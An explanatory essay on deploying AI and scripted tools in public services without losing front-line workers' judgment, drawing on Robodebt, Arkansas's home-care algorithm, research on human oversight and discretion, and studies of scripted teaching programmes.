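# Designing AI deployment to support rather than bypass front-line human judgment

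## What front-line judgment is and what it checks

Front-line practitioners, such as teachers, caseworkers, nurses and care assessors, deal directly with the people a service is for and decide their cases. They apply general rules to particular people, and their discretion is the range of choices open to them in a case. Governments have long tried to narrow that range with forms, scoring instruments and prescribed procedures. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now take over more of the judgment, often from workers who have far more cases than they can handle. But these workers are well placed to see when a rule or a tool has gone wrong, so designers have to work out how to lighten their load without losing that check.

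### A debt that did not exist

Australia assesses the earnings of people on income support fortnight by fortnight. Suppose a woman spent the first half of a year out of work, received benefits and truthfully declared no earnings, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging this over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe the government money. A front-line worker who asks when the job began can see that she does not.

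Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, when the government began using averaged incomes to raise debts in 2015, under the scheme later known as Robodebt. She told a later inquiry that Centrelink had previously averaged incomes sparingly and had directed its workers to check any mismatch with tax records. Under the scheme, The Canberra Times reports, recipients had to prove the debt wrong. Taylor began writing to her supervisor and a compliance help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A year later, the head of her department assured staff that the agency had not changed how it assessed income, and Taylor wrote back to tell her she had been misled. Senior officials met Taylor and said they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that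 nothing would change. The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government's top lawyer found it unlawful, and it affected at least 430,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

### Why front-line workers have discretion

Later research on front-line work still builds on *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980). Lipsky uses the term for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies. He argues that their front-line workers in effect make public policy, because what a welfare office does, for example, is the sum of what its caseworkers decide.

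Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. First, some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger. Second, some situations require a response to the individual. Uniform sentencing might reduce inequity, but the public also wants courts to weigh the circumstances of an offence. Third, discretion supports legitimacy by sustaining workers' self-regard and encouraging clients to believe that workers can help them. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. In most welfare departments, the regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so workers could consistently follow only the most basic ones.

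These workers never catch up, because demand for a free service tends to grow until it meets the supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where added lanes attracted more drivers and the traffic jam came back. He cites an estimate that the American poor needed 49,000 lawyers at the end of the 1960s and had perhaps 4,000. Extra staff also help less than one would hope. For example, adding one teacher to a school of 300 pupils reduces the average class size from 30 to 27.

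So workers develop ways of coping, and these become the service that clients receive. Workers ration the service by making people wait, or by making the process unpleasant enough that some give up. In one legal aid programme, about 40 percent of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Workers also fall back on routine. An observer in one criminal court found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Finally, workers sort clients into types because this is quicker than treating each person individually, which allows prejudice to affect their decisions. Lipsky argues that workers stereotype because they need to simplify, and that they draw the stereotypes from the surrounding society, whatever their own beliefs.

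Lipsky observes that coping acts as a barrier to unexpected information. Workers have reason to protect a routine that makes an impossible job bearable from inconvenient facts. This is his most awkward observation for anyone who hopes that practitioners will catch a tool's mistakes. The fair comparison for a tool is therefore a practitioner with a full caseload, who notices much less than the same person would with time to spare. Lipsky limits his claims to workplaces under this kind of pressure. He thought that lawyers whose office let them take only four or five cases at a time would behave differently.

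### Three things the judgment does

Practitioners' work includes fitting the rule to the case. A public housing manager sees degrees of need that the eligibility categories do not distinguish. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes how, in homelessness services, the standing rule gives a scarce place to the most vulnerable household, while the caseworker may have grounds to think that another household would gain more from it. This conflict arises without anyone making a mistake, because the rule is general and the caseworker knows something particular about the case.

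Correcting an error in a case is a different job from judging whether the rule suits it. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* describes the case of Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan who works. She qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, through a programme for disabled people who work. The rule suited her well enough, but the state's computer system did not register her disability and refused her. A disability rights lawyer had to help her through, which is roughly what happens when nobody inside the agency corrects such errors.

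Taylor's emails served a third function, which was to alert the organisation that the rule itself was faulty. This function can fail even when the other two work perfectly. A caseworker who quietly corrects every bad file protects her own clients but also hides the fault from the people who could remove it. Reporting also depends on someone acting on the report. The Australian Public Service Commission found that when officials raised concerns about Robodebt and received assurances, too few checked that anyone had acted on those assurances.

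Front-line oversight means noticing, correcting and reporting errors made by a rule, script or tool. It depends more than it may seem to on workers fitting rules to individual people, because that is often how they find out that a rule is wrong.

### From substitution to augmentation

Designs range from substitution, where a tool or script makes a decision the practitioner used to make, to augmentation, where the practitioner still makes the decision and the tool provides information, a check or more time.

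Arkansas substituted an algorithm for its assessors' judgment about home care. Assessors once had wide leeway to decide how many hours of care a disabled or elderly person needed. From 2016, they entered the person's answers into a computer, and an algorithm calculated the hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), an article in The Verge, describes a recipient, Dobbs, who learned from such an assessment that her hours would fall to 32 a week, although her condition had not improved. By her account, neither she nor the assessor quite understood why.

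Some tools go further and make recommendations. Avola, for example, advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. According to its entry in a public register of algorithms, it makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because it assumes that a caseworker can tell when the advice is wrong and will not defer to it simply because it seems objective.

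The tool can also check decisions after they are made. In a 2026 interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Stephen Goldsmith, a professor of urban policy, described software that compares city inspectors' decisions across a whole team. It alerts a supervisor when an inspector issues warnings where colleagues issue fines, or when enforcement correlates with race. In its most limited role, the tool does only paperwork, which Goldsmith hopes will let workers spend less time typing and more time judging. Lipsky's example of a social worker who spends 60 percent of her time on forms suggests how much time this might save.

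A product's place on the range depends on the question being considered. Some Canadian government systems rank and flag cases but leave every decision to an analyst. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) points out that these systems still shape which cases the analyst attends to.

### What oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions, so her presence alone is not enough. She needs causal power, meaning she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and the action that would avert it. She needs the self-control to choose that action, stay attentive and follow through. She also needs intentions that fit the role, so she must want to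 prevent the harm. The paper bases these conditions on arguments from philosophy, psychology and law, and treats effectiveness as a matter of degree.

Front-line judgment requires five things: power to change the result, information the tool lacks, time, skill, and a reason to object. Sterz and colleagues do not list time or skill among their conditions. They treat time pressure as something that undermines power and knowledge, and they leave competence out of the definition because it makes a person more likely to meet the other conditions. Designers have reason to list both separately, since time depends on staffing levels and skill depends on training.

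A deployment can remove any of the five and leave the rest in place. The Arkansas assessors still met the client and kept whatever skill they had, but they lost power. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when the state later asked whether it could go back to the old method, a federal official replied that it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. Overseers can also have power in appearance only. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. In hindsight, Taylor's meeting with senior officials looks like one.

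Front-line workers may also have the power to override a default result, but only a limited number of times. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a series of decisions. Her best policy is to override only when the gain in the current case reaches a threshold, which is the value of keeping the override for later. With two decisions left and one override, the threshold equals the average gain she can expect from the second decision. Suppose the default is already the better choice half the time, and that in the other half overriding it gains ten points of welfare on average. The threshold is then 0.5 × 10 = 5, so a caseworker who sees a gain of four points lets the default stand, even though overriding it would improve this case. Records from homelessness services in St. Louis loosely fit the model. When departures freed places in a type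 of housing, caseworkers' overrides shifted towards it, although the researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from the data and offer the pattern only as description. If they are right, an unchanged default is weak evidence that the caseworker agreed with it.

Around 2011, a new formula in Idaho cut some severely disabled people's care funds by as much as 42 percent. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The officials who received the appeals could not understand it either. A lawyer for the recipients said these officials would conclude that they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result, according to a Verge article republished in part by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

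The other requirements can be lost less noticeably. An overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning has no time to look anything up. Physicians with little experience of a disease are less likely to recognise a system's wrong diagnosis of it, though practice on deliberately faulty outputs can help. The reason to object can weaken too. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad result stand. Losing one requirement can also weaken the others. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one.

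Even a practitioner with all five is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is most likely where the system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is then partly rational, because attention is limited and other work needs it more. After a long run without bad consequences, carelessness becomes a habit. Improving the tool can therefore make it less likely that anyone catches the errors it still makes.

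### The case for substitution

Much of the best evidence for taking decisions away from front-line workers comes from Lipsky, who did not recommend it. He describes legal aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively worked on about a dozen cases. A lawyer's judgment cannot protect clients whose cases the lawyer never gets to, whereas software can apply a rule to every case. Lipsky also cites a study of Chicago emergency rooms in which black patients waited a little over three minutes longer than white patients. No patient could have noticed that gap, and probably no nurse did, because it appears only when someone compares many cases. Such comparisons are easier when a formula treats every file alike than when a few hundred people each use their own judgment.

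Consistency also matters to the people affected. Arkansas officials said that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A disabled person's hours of care should not depend on which assessor visits, and workers who can bend a rule for some clients can also refuse to bend it for others. *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, by Young, Bullock and Lecy, finds that AI can improve on human discretion in individual tasks by working at larger scale, costing less and raising quality. A standard tool need not mean cuts for most people. When Nebraska changed its assessment tool for disability services, more than half of roughly 3,400 people kept the same funding, about a quarter moved up a tier and almost 600 lost money, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. Human overseers may not reliably correct a tool's faults, since the research that Sterz and colleagues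 review found that people override accurate outputs as well as accept wrong ones.

Some of the case for these tools is weaker in practice than on paper. Recipients in Arkansas pointed out that there was little evidence of the favouritism the state complained of. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, Robodebt did not deliver its expected savings. Young and colleagues themselves have serious concerns about equity and manageability. *Calculated Need*, an advocacy report on home care by Osman, Paul and Weil, argues that such tools do not measure need at all, because each American state sets its own threshold and a person who qualifies in one may not qualify in the next. This is a good reason not to call the tools objective, but a weaker reason not to use them, because an assessor with full discretion would also have to set a threshold somewhere.

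The harder problem is that a mistake in the code affects everyone it applies to, while a prejudiced assessor harms only the people on her own caseload. The company that implemented the Arkansas tool failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced hundreds of people's hours of care. The Markup (2020) reports that the fault came to light only through a lawsuit. By one legislator's figures, published in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, only 9 of the 281 people who appealed over two years succeeded. A disability lawyer explained that they could win by showing that the notice was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded something wrongly, but not by arguing that the formula was mistaken. Brant Fries, a professor of public health who develops and defends such assessment systems, says he advises states to phase in the changes and give people some room to adjust the results,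 but that Arkansas did not follow this advice.

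## Finding out which judgments workers make

A designer who wants to take work off practitioners without losing their judgment first has to know which judgments they make. The written procedure lists the decisions a worker has to record but leaves out much of what she does to reach them.

A designer working only from the official criteria for Dutch student grants would not have known how officials decided who got them. Officially, an applicant had to be gifted enough for a grant and poor enough to need one. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials judged this before computers arrived. When parents were small shopkeepers without proper accounts, officials estimated their income. Most officials knew their students, and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on, or asked the dean about their progress. Officials also decided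 that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Case records do not show which judgments workers make. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) cites Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 study of Dutch subsidies, where the monitoring system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they used.

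With enough records, a designer can identify which decisions to ask workers about. Caseworkers in the St. Louis homelessness services had no scoring formula between 2008 and 2014, so Pokharel and colleagues inferred their usual practice from placement records. The researchers trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, on 34 facts about each household. They treated its prediction as the usual choice and counted every departure from it as a use of discretion. A departure might mean that the caseworker knew something that wasn't in the database, made a mistake, or acted on prejudice. The records look the same in each case, so someone still has to ask the caseworker.

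### Where the judgment goes when software arrives

Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers changed large public agencies in stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases and use computers, if at all, to store data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through fixed electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases from beginning to end, and the remaining staff design systems, manage the process or help the public.

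The grant office went through all of this in about thirty years. It installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a printed decision needs categories and those categories determine what information an official has to collect. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for each application but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students were increasingly entering the data themselves.

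Speeding fines changed faster. A Dutch police officer used to stop the car and choose between a warning and a ticket, partly based on the impression the driver made. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the circumstances, and a judge might then do the same. In 1990 a new law and a central computer system replaced most of this. Cameras now photograph the number plate and the system sends the fine. Unless the driver appeals, no official weighs the circumstances. Under the old arrangement, the prosecutor might lower the fine if the driver could show that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this.

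On this account, the discretion has moved to the people who write the software. They have to define vague terms and decide how one agency's data will feed another's, and each choice applies to everyone. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

Bovens and Zouridis studied agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and they expressly exclude teachers, health workers and judges from their argument. They expect software to take over most easily where the law has an if-then form, and less easily where it lists interests for an official to weigh.

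Bovens and Zouridis also cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson of the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies. Quality rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system supported only part of it, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three. Much of the AI that agencies now give to caseworkers also supports only part of a decision, so keeping a person in the process may not be the safe option.

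### What later research found

In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen (2018) reviewed 44 articles on computerised routines and analyses that influence or replace officials' judgment. They suggest that these tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service but weaken professional and relational ones. That fits the grant office, where computers ended both the phone calls to students and the deduction for sewing.

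Reviewers since then have mostly found that discretion changes form, and less often that it disappears. Luo (2024), in *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a master's thesis that reviews the literature, concludes that new technology brings new kinds of discretion and that the full shift to system-level bureaucracy has little empirical support. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, compared 21 case studies from five sectors. Discretion shrank most in employment services, where much of the work is sorting job seekers into categories. Polish caseworkers could override the category their system assigned but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases. They kept some choice over how to enter and interpret the answers the system used. The policymakers who wrote the scoring rules used criteria that are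 not in the legislation, such as a job seeker's willingness to commute long distances. In Portugal, workers largely kept deciding for themselves because the system was immature and ran on data from 2009 and 2010.

Some of the new forms of discretion would not appear in any manual. Putri and Syahrina mention American child-welfare workers who altered the scores they entered to raise payments to foster carers. A designer who looked only at overrides would miss this, because the workers exercised their judgment before the result appeared. The sector comparison includes only one study each for policing and the courts, so it is better evidence that discretion takes many forms than of which form a particular service will see.

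*Justitia ex machina* (Kolkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that the researchers helped a Dutch court develop for processing traffic fine appeals. Judges still made the final decisions, but the software took over repetitive parts of the paralegals' preparation. It listed the documents, selected the relevant ones and made a first assessment. Putri and Syahrina report that paralegals correctly identified the judge's decision 67 percent of the time without the system and 48 percent with it. Someone who counted only final decisions as judgments would have missed this change.

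De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. They analysed 549 complete responses, 82 of them from inspectors who used a new system called INSPECT. These inspectors entered their observations and the system produced a verdict, which could include a fine. An inspector who disagreed with the verdict needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

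Inspectors who used INSPECT felt they had less room to decide than those who did not. The difference was about half a point on a ten-point scale and passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Users were also slightly more inclined to apply rules strictly. Contrary to what the researchers expected, they seemed to pay more attention to the views of colleagues and others, though this too is a weak result. There was no clear difference in how much they explained the rules or weighed mitigating circumstances. The survey took place at one point in time, so users may have differed from non-users before they saw the software. The government cancelled INSPECT a few months later because of its cost and poor project management.

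De Boer and Raaphorst's most important result for a designer is that perceived discretion did not explain the differences in how inspectors enforced. They had expected inspectors to enforce differently because they felt less free. Researchers in this field distinguish between the discretion that rules grant, the discretion that workers use, and the discretion that workers think they have. A staff survey measures only the last of these. It is worth doing, but it cannot replace watching workers decide cases.

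### Whether workers still expect to answer for the decision

Front-line oversight also depends on workers having a reason to object. One reason is felt accountability, a worker's sense that she will have to answer for her decisions. Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation*, tested how AI assistance affects it. In a two-by-two experiment with 399 respondents, they used short written scenarios (vignettes) to examine AI assistance together with gender representation, the idea that officials act on behalf of citizens who share their gender.

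AI assistance lowered felt accountability, which the researchers measured in three parts: whether people expect to have to explain themselves, whether they think those who would ask have a right to, and whether they think those people know enough to judge the answer. The first fell most. Reduced discretion was a key mechanism, which makes sense because people are unlikely to feel answerable for a choice they do not think they made. Gender representation unexpectedly made the decline worse.

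People reading a scenario can report how they would feel, but their answers do not show that they would let a bad result through at work. The Dutch survey gives reason for caution, because feeling less free did not explain what inspectors did. Still, the experiment suggests finding out, before changing any judgment, whether anyone currently asks the worker to explain it. If nobody does, a tool that makes the decision feel less like the worker's own removes one of the few remaining reasons to check it.

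### What override counts can and cannot reveal

A low override rate in an existing system, such as the Polish figure of 4 percent, does not by itself show that workers no longer need to make a judgment. A caseworker with a limited number of overrides may leave a default alone even when she disagrees with it, as in the model by Pokharel and colleagues.

The limit in that model stands for several kinds of scarcity at once, including free housing places, her own time and how many departures from the default her managers will tolerate. With τ decisions left, counting the present one, and k overrides in hand, her threshold for using one is

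V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the most welfare she can expect from the remaining decisions. The formula compares entering the next decision with all her overrides and entering it with one fewer.

The main result is that the size of the stakes has no effect on how often the caseworker overrides. If a household's improvement from getting a place is a + sX, where X is a random quantity, s scales it and a shifts it. An override moves the place from one household to another, so its gain is the difference between two such improvements, in which a cancels and s multiplies the rest. The threshold depends on future gains of the same kind, so s multiplies it too, and the same cases exceed it. In the earlier example, the threshold was five points, so the caseworker would pass up a gain of four. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would be 500 and she would pass up a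 gain of 400.

The shape of the distribution does change her behaviour. If most overrides bring similar gains, she gains little by waiting and uses them early. If a few bring enormous gains, as when a placement heads off a safety crisis, she holds back. The researchers calculated this for a caseworker with two decisions and one override, using lognormal distributions, in which a few values can be very large. She overrides at the first decision about 32 percent of the time when the improvements are spread fairly evenly, and about 20 percent when the spread is much more uneven. A low override rate could therefore mean that her judgments hardly matter or that they occasionally matter a great deal.

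The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much an override would gain, which no real caseworker does. The St. Louis records, which loosely fit the model, also show how strongly free places mattered. Caseworkers there chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more stability. When departures from transitional housing in the previous week rose by about four households, a typical increase, the odds of a caseworker sending a household to shelter against the usual pattern were 19 percent lower. The odds of an override of any kind were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

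Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict the effect of free places, and that households that have waited over a weekend may simply arrive in worse shape. The pattern is still uncomfortable for the households, because whether a caseworker departs from her usual choice may depend partly on the week they arrive.

### Judgments worth losing

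A designer who looks for hidden judgments will find some prejudice, which is a worse source of unequal treatment than timing. The official who made the deduction for girls who could sew saw it as a front-line judgment based on knowledge of the individual. De Boer and Raaphorst cite three studies in which automated systems took less account of individual characteristics than officials did, and outcomes became less unequal. One was about assigning pupils to morning or afternoon classes, which school principals used to do. Another was about unemployment benefits, where claimants gave information by telephone instead of face to face.

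Offering workers advice may not be enough to correct a prejudice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that street-level bureaucrats trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. An official who already believes that a girl needs less money will tend to trust the tool when it agrees with her, but she needs its advice when it disagrees. Substituting software for her judgment would stop her, though a designer who wrote the sewing deduction into the software would have made things worse.

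Deciding which discretion to keep is easier when each kind is considered separately. The old Dutch traffic system let a prosecutor reduce a fine because a sign was missing, and let a police officer go easy on a driver who made a good impression. The 1990 reform removed both, but there is a much better case for removing the officer's leniency than the prosecutor's.

### An inventory of judgments

A designer can keep such judgments apart by listing each one separately and recording five things about it. The first is how often it arises, which shows how much time a tool could save. The second is how serious an error would be, since frequency does not indicate this. The third is which facts it depends on that never reach the file, because a tool will not have them. The fourth is how much competent workers disagree, which shows whether there is a settled answer to automate. The fifth is who would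 notice a mistake, because that person may be the only check left once the tool is running.

Most of this information has to come from the workplace. To find facts that the form leaves out, the designer can sit in on interviews and afterwards ask the worker what else she took into account. To measure disagreement, the designer can have several experienced workers decide the same past cases separately. Past errors are useful too, particularly how each one was discovered.

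The table shows a completed inventory for an imaginary caseworker in a homelessness service. She checks whether each household's income is below the limit for help, and she chooses which household gets a vacant place in transitional housing.

| | Is the household's income below the limit? | Which household gets the vacant place? |
|---|---|---|
| How often it arises | Several times a day | About twice a week |
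| What an error costs | A wrong refusal delays help until the household appeals. A wrong approval costs the service money. | A household that needed stability stays in a shelter, while one that would have managed anyway occupies the place for months. |
| Facts that never reach the file | A job ended last week. A payment into the account was a loan from a relative. | A violent former partner knows the address of the shelter. A child has just settled at a school nearby. |
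| How much competent workers disagree | Very little, given the same payslips | Often, because they weigh need against likely benefit differently |
| Who would notice a mistake | The household, which gets a refusal and can send in a payslip | Perhaps nobody. The other households may never learn that there was a vacancy. |

The income check takes far more of her week, and software could do the arithmetic as long as someone still asks whether the job exists. Automating the choice of household would save her little time, and its mistakes would be much harder to find.

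Her choice of household may still be a poor one. If her colleagues would often choose differently, a family's chances depend on who is on duty, and the designer should check whether the differences follow race, sex or anything else that ought not to matter. Workers can also agree on a poor judgment, as the Dutch grant officials may well have done about the sewing.

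## Deciding what to standardise: the results of scripted lessons

After making an inventory, a designer still has to choose which judgments to settle in advance. Schools have been making that choice for more than fifty years. A scripted curriculum prescribes the order of the lessons, their pace and often the teacher's exact words, so it is a substitution design without AI. Because schools test their pupils, researchers have been able to measure how the scripts affected them.

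### How a scripted lesson works

In a scripted lesson on the letter m, for example, a teacher of six-year-olds might touch the letter on the board and read from her guide: "This sound is mmm. What sound?" She drops her hand to signal everyone to answer at once. If one child says "nnn", the guide also gives her the correction. She says "My turn: mmm. Your turn," waits for the right answer, practises a letter the class already knows and then returns to m to see whether the correction has lasted. The guide sets out which letter comes next, how to explain it and how to correct a mistake, but the teacher still has to hear the mistake.

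Real guides can be even more detailed. Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Kenya, sends its guides to teachers' tablets. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) describes cues for when to erase the board, praise a pupil or walk around the class. "Check, respond, leave" means the teacher should look at one child's work, comment briefly and move on. According to Education Next's *Meta-Analysis Confirms Effectiveness of an Old School Approach*, teachers often find a scripted programme much harder to teach than a less prescribed one.

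American districts buy scripts partly because they are short of teachers and their teachers are short of time. Korbey (2025), in *Why US schools have fallen in love with scripted lessons*, reports that nearly 40 percent of districts began a recent school year with at least one teaching post unfilled. A script lets new teachers, and those who have to teach outside their subject, start sooner. It also replaces the lesson planning that teachers do at home, which took the average teacher in one survey 12 hours a week. A teacher in Iowa told Korbey that she no longer worked 65 or 70 hours a week now that she had a curriculum to follow. But the economist Matthew Kraft thinks scripts appealed because they were faster and perhaps cheaper than professionalising the workforce, and that the loss of autonomy has added to the shortage.

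### The dispute over Project Follow Through

In the late 1960s the US government began Project Follow Through, in which sponsors ran their own models of early schooling in poor communities. One model was Siegfried Engelmann's Direct Instruction, a scripted programme that teaches reading and arithmetic by building up from small component skills.

Direct Instruction became famous for its results in a comparison of nine teaching models. Athabasca University's *Direct Instruction Evidence*, which is sympathetic to the programme, reports that disadvantaged children typically scored around the 20th percentile, while pupils in Direct Instruction came close to the national average in reading, mathematics, spelling and language. Direct Instruction was also the only model with consistently positive effects on basic skills, problem solving and self-esteem, and the models designed to raise self-esteem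 appeared to lower it.

Abt Associates, the firm that analysed the data, concluded that models emphasising basic skills worked better than the rest. A panel of four academics disagreed in *No Simple Answer* (House, Glass and colleagues, 1978). They argued that the basic skills category was misleading, because nearly all 13 models in the evaluation taught reading, writing and arithmetic. The tests favoured spelling, punctuation and the mechanics of arithmetic, and did not include reading aloud or writing a story. The groups of children also differed before they started, and no statistical adjustment could fully remove those differences. When the panel reanalysed some of the scores by a method it considered equally defensible, it found no reliable differences between the types of model.

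The panel accepted the evaluation's finding that the same model's results varied greatly from one district to the next. Local conditions affected achievement more than the choice of model did. An official letter of 1977 used this variation against Direct Instruction, saying that no approach had been consistently effective in every project. The programme's developers objected, in *The Ultimate Rejection of Follow Through Data*, that the government's own synthesis had identified one model as generally effective.

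Both statements can be true, since a programme can have the best average and still fail in some towns. The panel's complaint about the tests is a good reason to doubt that Direct Instruction offered the best education overall, but little reason to doubt that the script taught spelling and arithmetic, which the tests did measure. RTI International, a research organisation that runs literacy projects, cites a later meta-analysis of 328 studies in which direct instruction methods raised results by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 71st.

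### Success for All, Open Court and Reading First

Success for All, which began in Baltimore in 1987, reorganises the whole school. It groups children by reading level across classes for 90 minutes a day, tests them every eight weeks and provides tutors for those who fall behind. A school can adopt it only if 80 percent of its teachers vote in favour. Skindrud and Gersten (2006) report in *An Evaluation of Two Contrasting Approaches for Improving Reading Achievement* that the developers' own comparisons with matched schools showed gains of about half a standard deviation. Independent studies were less favourable. In Baltimore, pupils in the programme did better than the comparison group, but after six years only 12.5 percent of them were reading at or above grade level.

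Geoffrey Borman and colleagues, who included the programme's co-developer Robert Slavin, then ran a national trial that assigned schools to the programme at random. They followed children in 35 schools from kindergarten to second grade and published the final results in 2007. Pupils in Success for All schools were ahead by about 0.33 standard deviations in decoding (sounding out unfamiliar words) and about 0.21 in understanding a passage. Both gains are worthwhile, but they are well below the developers' earlier figure.

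In the late 1990s Sacramento tried Success for All in some schools and Open Court, a more prescriptive programme, in the rest. Open Court prescribes what pupils read through sixth grade, while Success for All lets the school choose its reading books from second grade on. Skindrud and Gersten matched four Success for All schools with eight Open Court schools of similar poverty and followed 936 pupils for two years. Among pupils who started in second grade, those in Open Court were ahead in reading by 0.41 standard deviations after one year and 0.30 after two. Pupils who started in third grade did almost equally well in both programmes.

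Among the weakest quarter of readers in the younger group, Open Court pupils were ahead of Success for All pupils by 0.73 standard deviations after one year and 0.67 after two. Skindrud and Gersten had expected Success for All to help these readers more, since it grouped and tutored them while Open Court mostly taught the whole class together.

This apparent advantage for the tighter script calls for caution. Open Court schools spent 150 minutes a day on reading and language, against 90 to 150 in Success for All schools. After the researchers removed pupils who had moved, missed a test or repeated a year, 57 percent of the original group remained. Blueprints' *Open Court Reading*, an entry in a register that rates programmes for children, also criticises the analysis for treating pupils as independent of their schools, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

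Open Court did less well in randomised trials. Blueprints describes a 2008 trial that assigned 57 classrooms to Open Court or their usual teaching and found gains of 0.19 standard deviations in vocabulary and 0.12 in comprehension. A larger trial, published in 2018, randomised 49 schools in seven districts and found no overall gain after two years. Hispanic pupils did better with Open Court, but girls and first graders did worse. Teachers averaged 3.88 out of 4 for delivery quality in recorded lessons, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain the result. Blueprints found faults in the larger trial's design and still rates the programme as promising, based on the smaller trial.

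Reading First, a federal programme created in 2001, paid for research-based reading instruction in low-achieving schools. It left the choice of curriculum to states and districts, though California allowed schools only two options. The official Reading First Impact Study, published in 2008, compared 248 schools on either side of the cut-off for funding. Teachers in the funded schools spent more time on phonics and the other recommended components. First graders who took a decoding test in 2007 scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher, but comprehension did not improve significantly in any of the three grades tested.

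### Scripts in lower-income countries

The largest gains come from the Bridge schools in Kenya. At the time of the study, Bridge ran more than 400 schools and paid its teachers between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers earned. Only 23 percent of its primary teachers had a teaching certificate when hired.

A scholarship programme offered 10,000 children two free years at Bridge. More than 25,000 applied, so a lottery decided who got a place, and Gray-Lobe and colleagues later tested winners and losers. Among primary pupils who would otherwise probably have gone to a public school, winners scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on average. But winning changed the school of only about 35 in every 100 winners. Some of the rest would have gone to Bridge anyway, and others never took up the place. If the scholarship made no difference to pupils whose school it did not change, the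 whole gain must come from those 35, and their average gain was about

0.29 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.83 standard deviations.

The researchers' fuller calculation gives 0.81. Over two years, pupils at Bridge learned nearly nine-tenths of a school year more than they would have elsewhere. In the pre-primary classes, the extra gain was almost one and a half years.

Rote learning does not seem to explain this. When the researchers left out questions that pupils could answer from memory, primary pupils were still 0.8 of a year ahead. They did about as well as other children when asked to think of unusual uses for a spoon, a common test of creativity. The weakest pupils gained most. The researchers detected no difference in the effect between experienced and inexperienced teachers, or between Bridge schools.

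Bridge's effects appeared much more uniform across schools than Follow Through's, which depended more on the town than on the teaching model. This may be because Bridge controlled hiring, buildings and supervision as well as lessons. But the test for differences between schools was not very sensitive, and a separate estimate suggests that the effects did vary, with a standard deviation of about a third of a school year.

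Bridge's guides are very detailed, but other projects have done well with much less detail. In a 2018 report on its own work, RTI International compared 34 teachers' guides from 19 projects in 13 countries. On average, its programmes with guides raised children's reading speed by 6.1 correct words per minute. RTI scored each guide for how heavily it was scripted, giving up to 50 points for pages per lesson and up to 50 for words per page. Scores ranged from 19.5 for an Indonesian guide to 82.4 for a French one in Haiti, which had 3,679 words per lesson.

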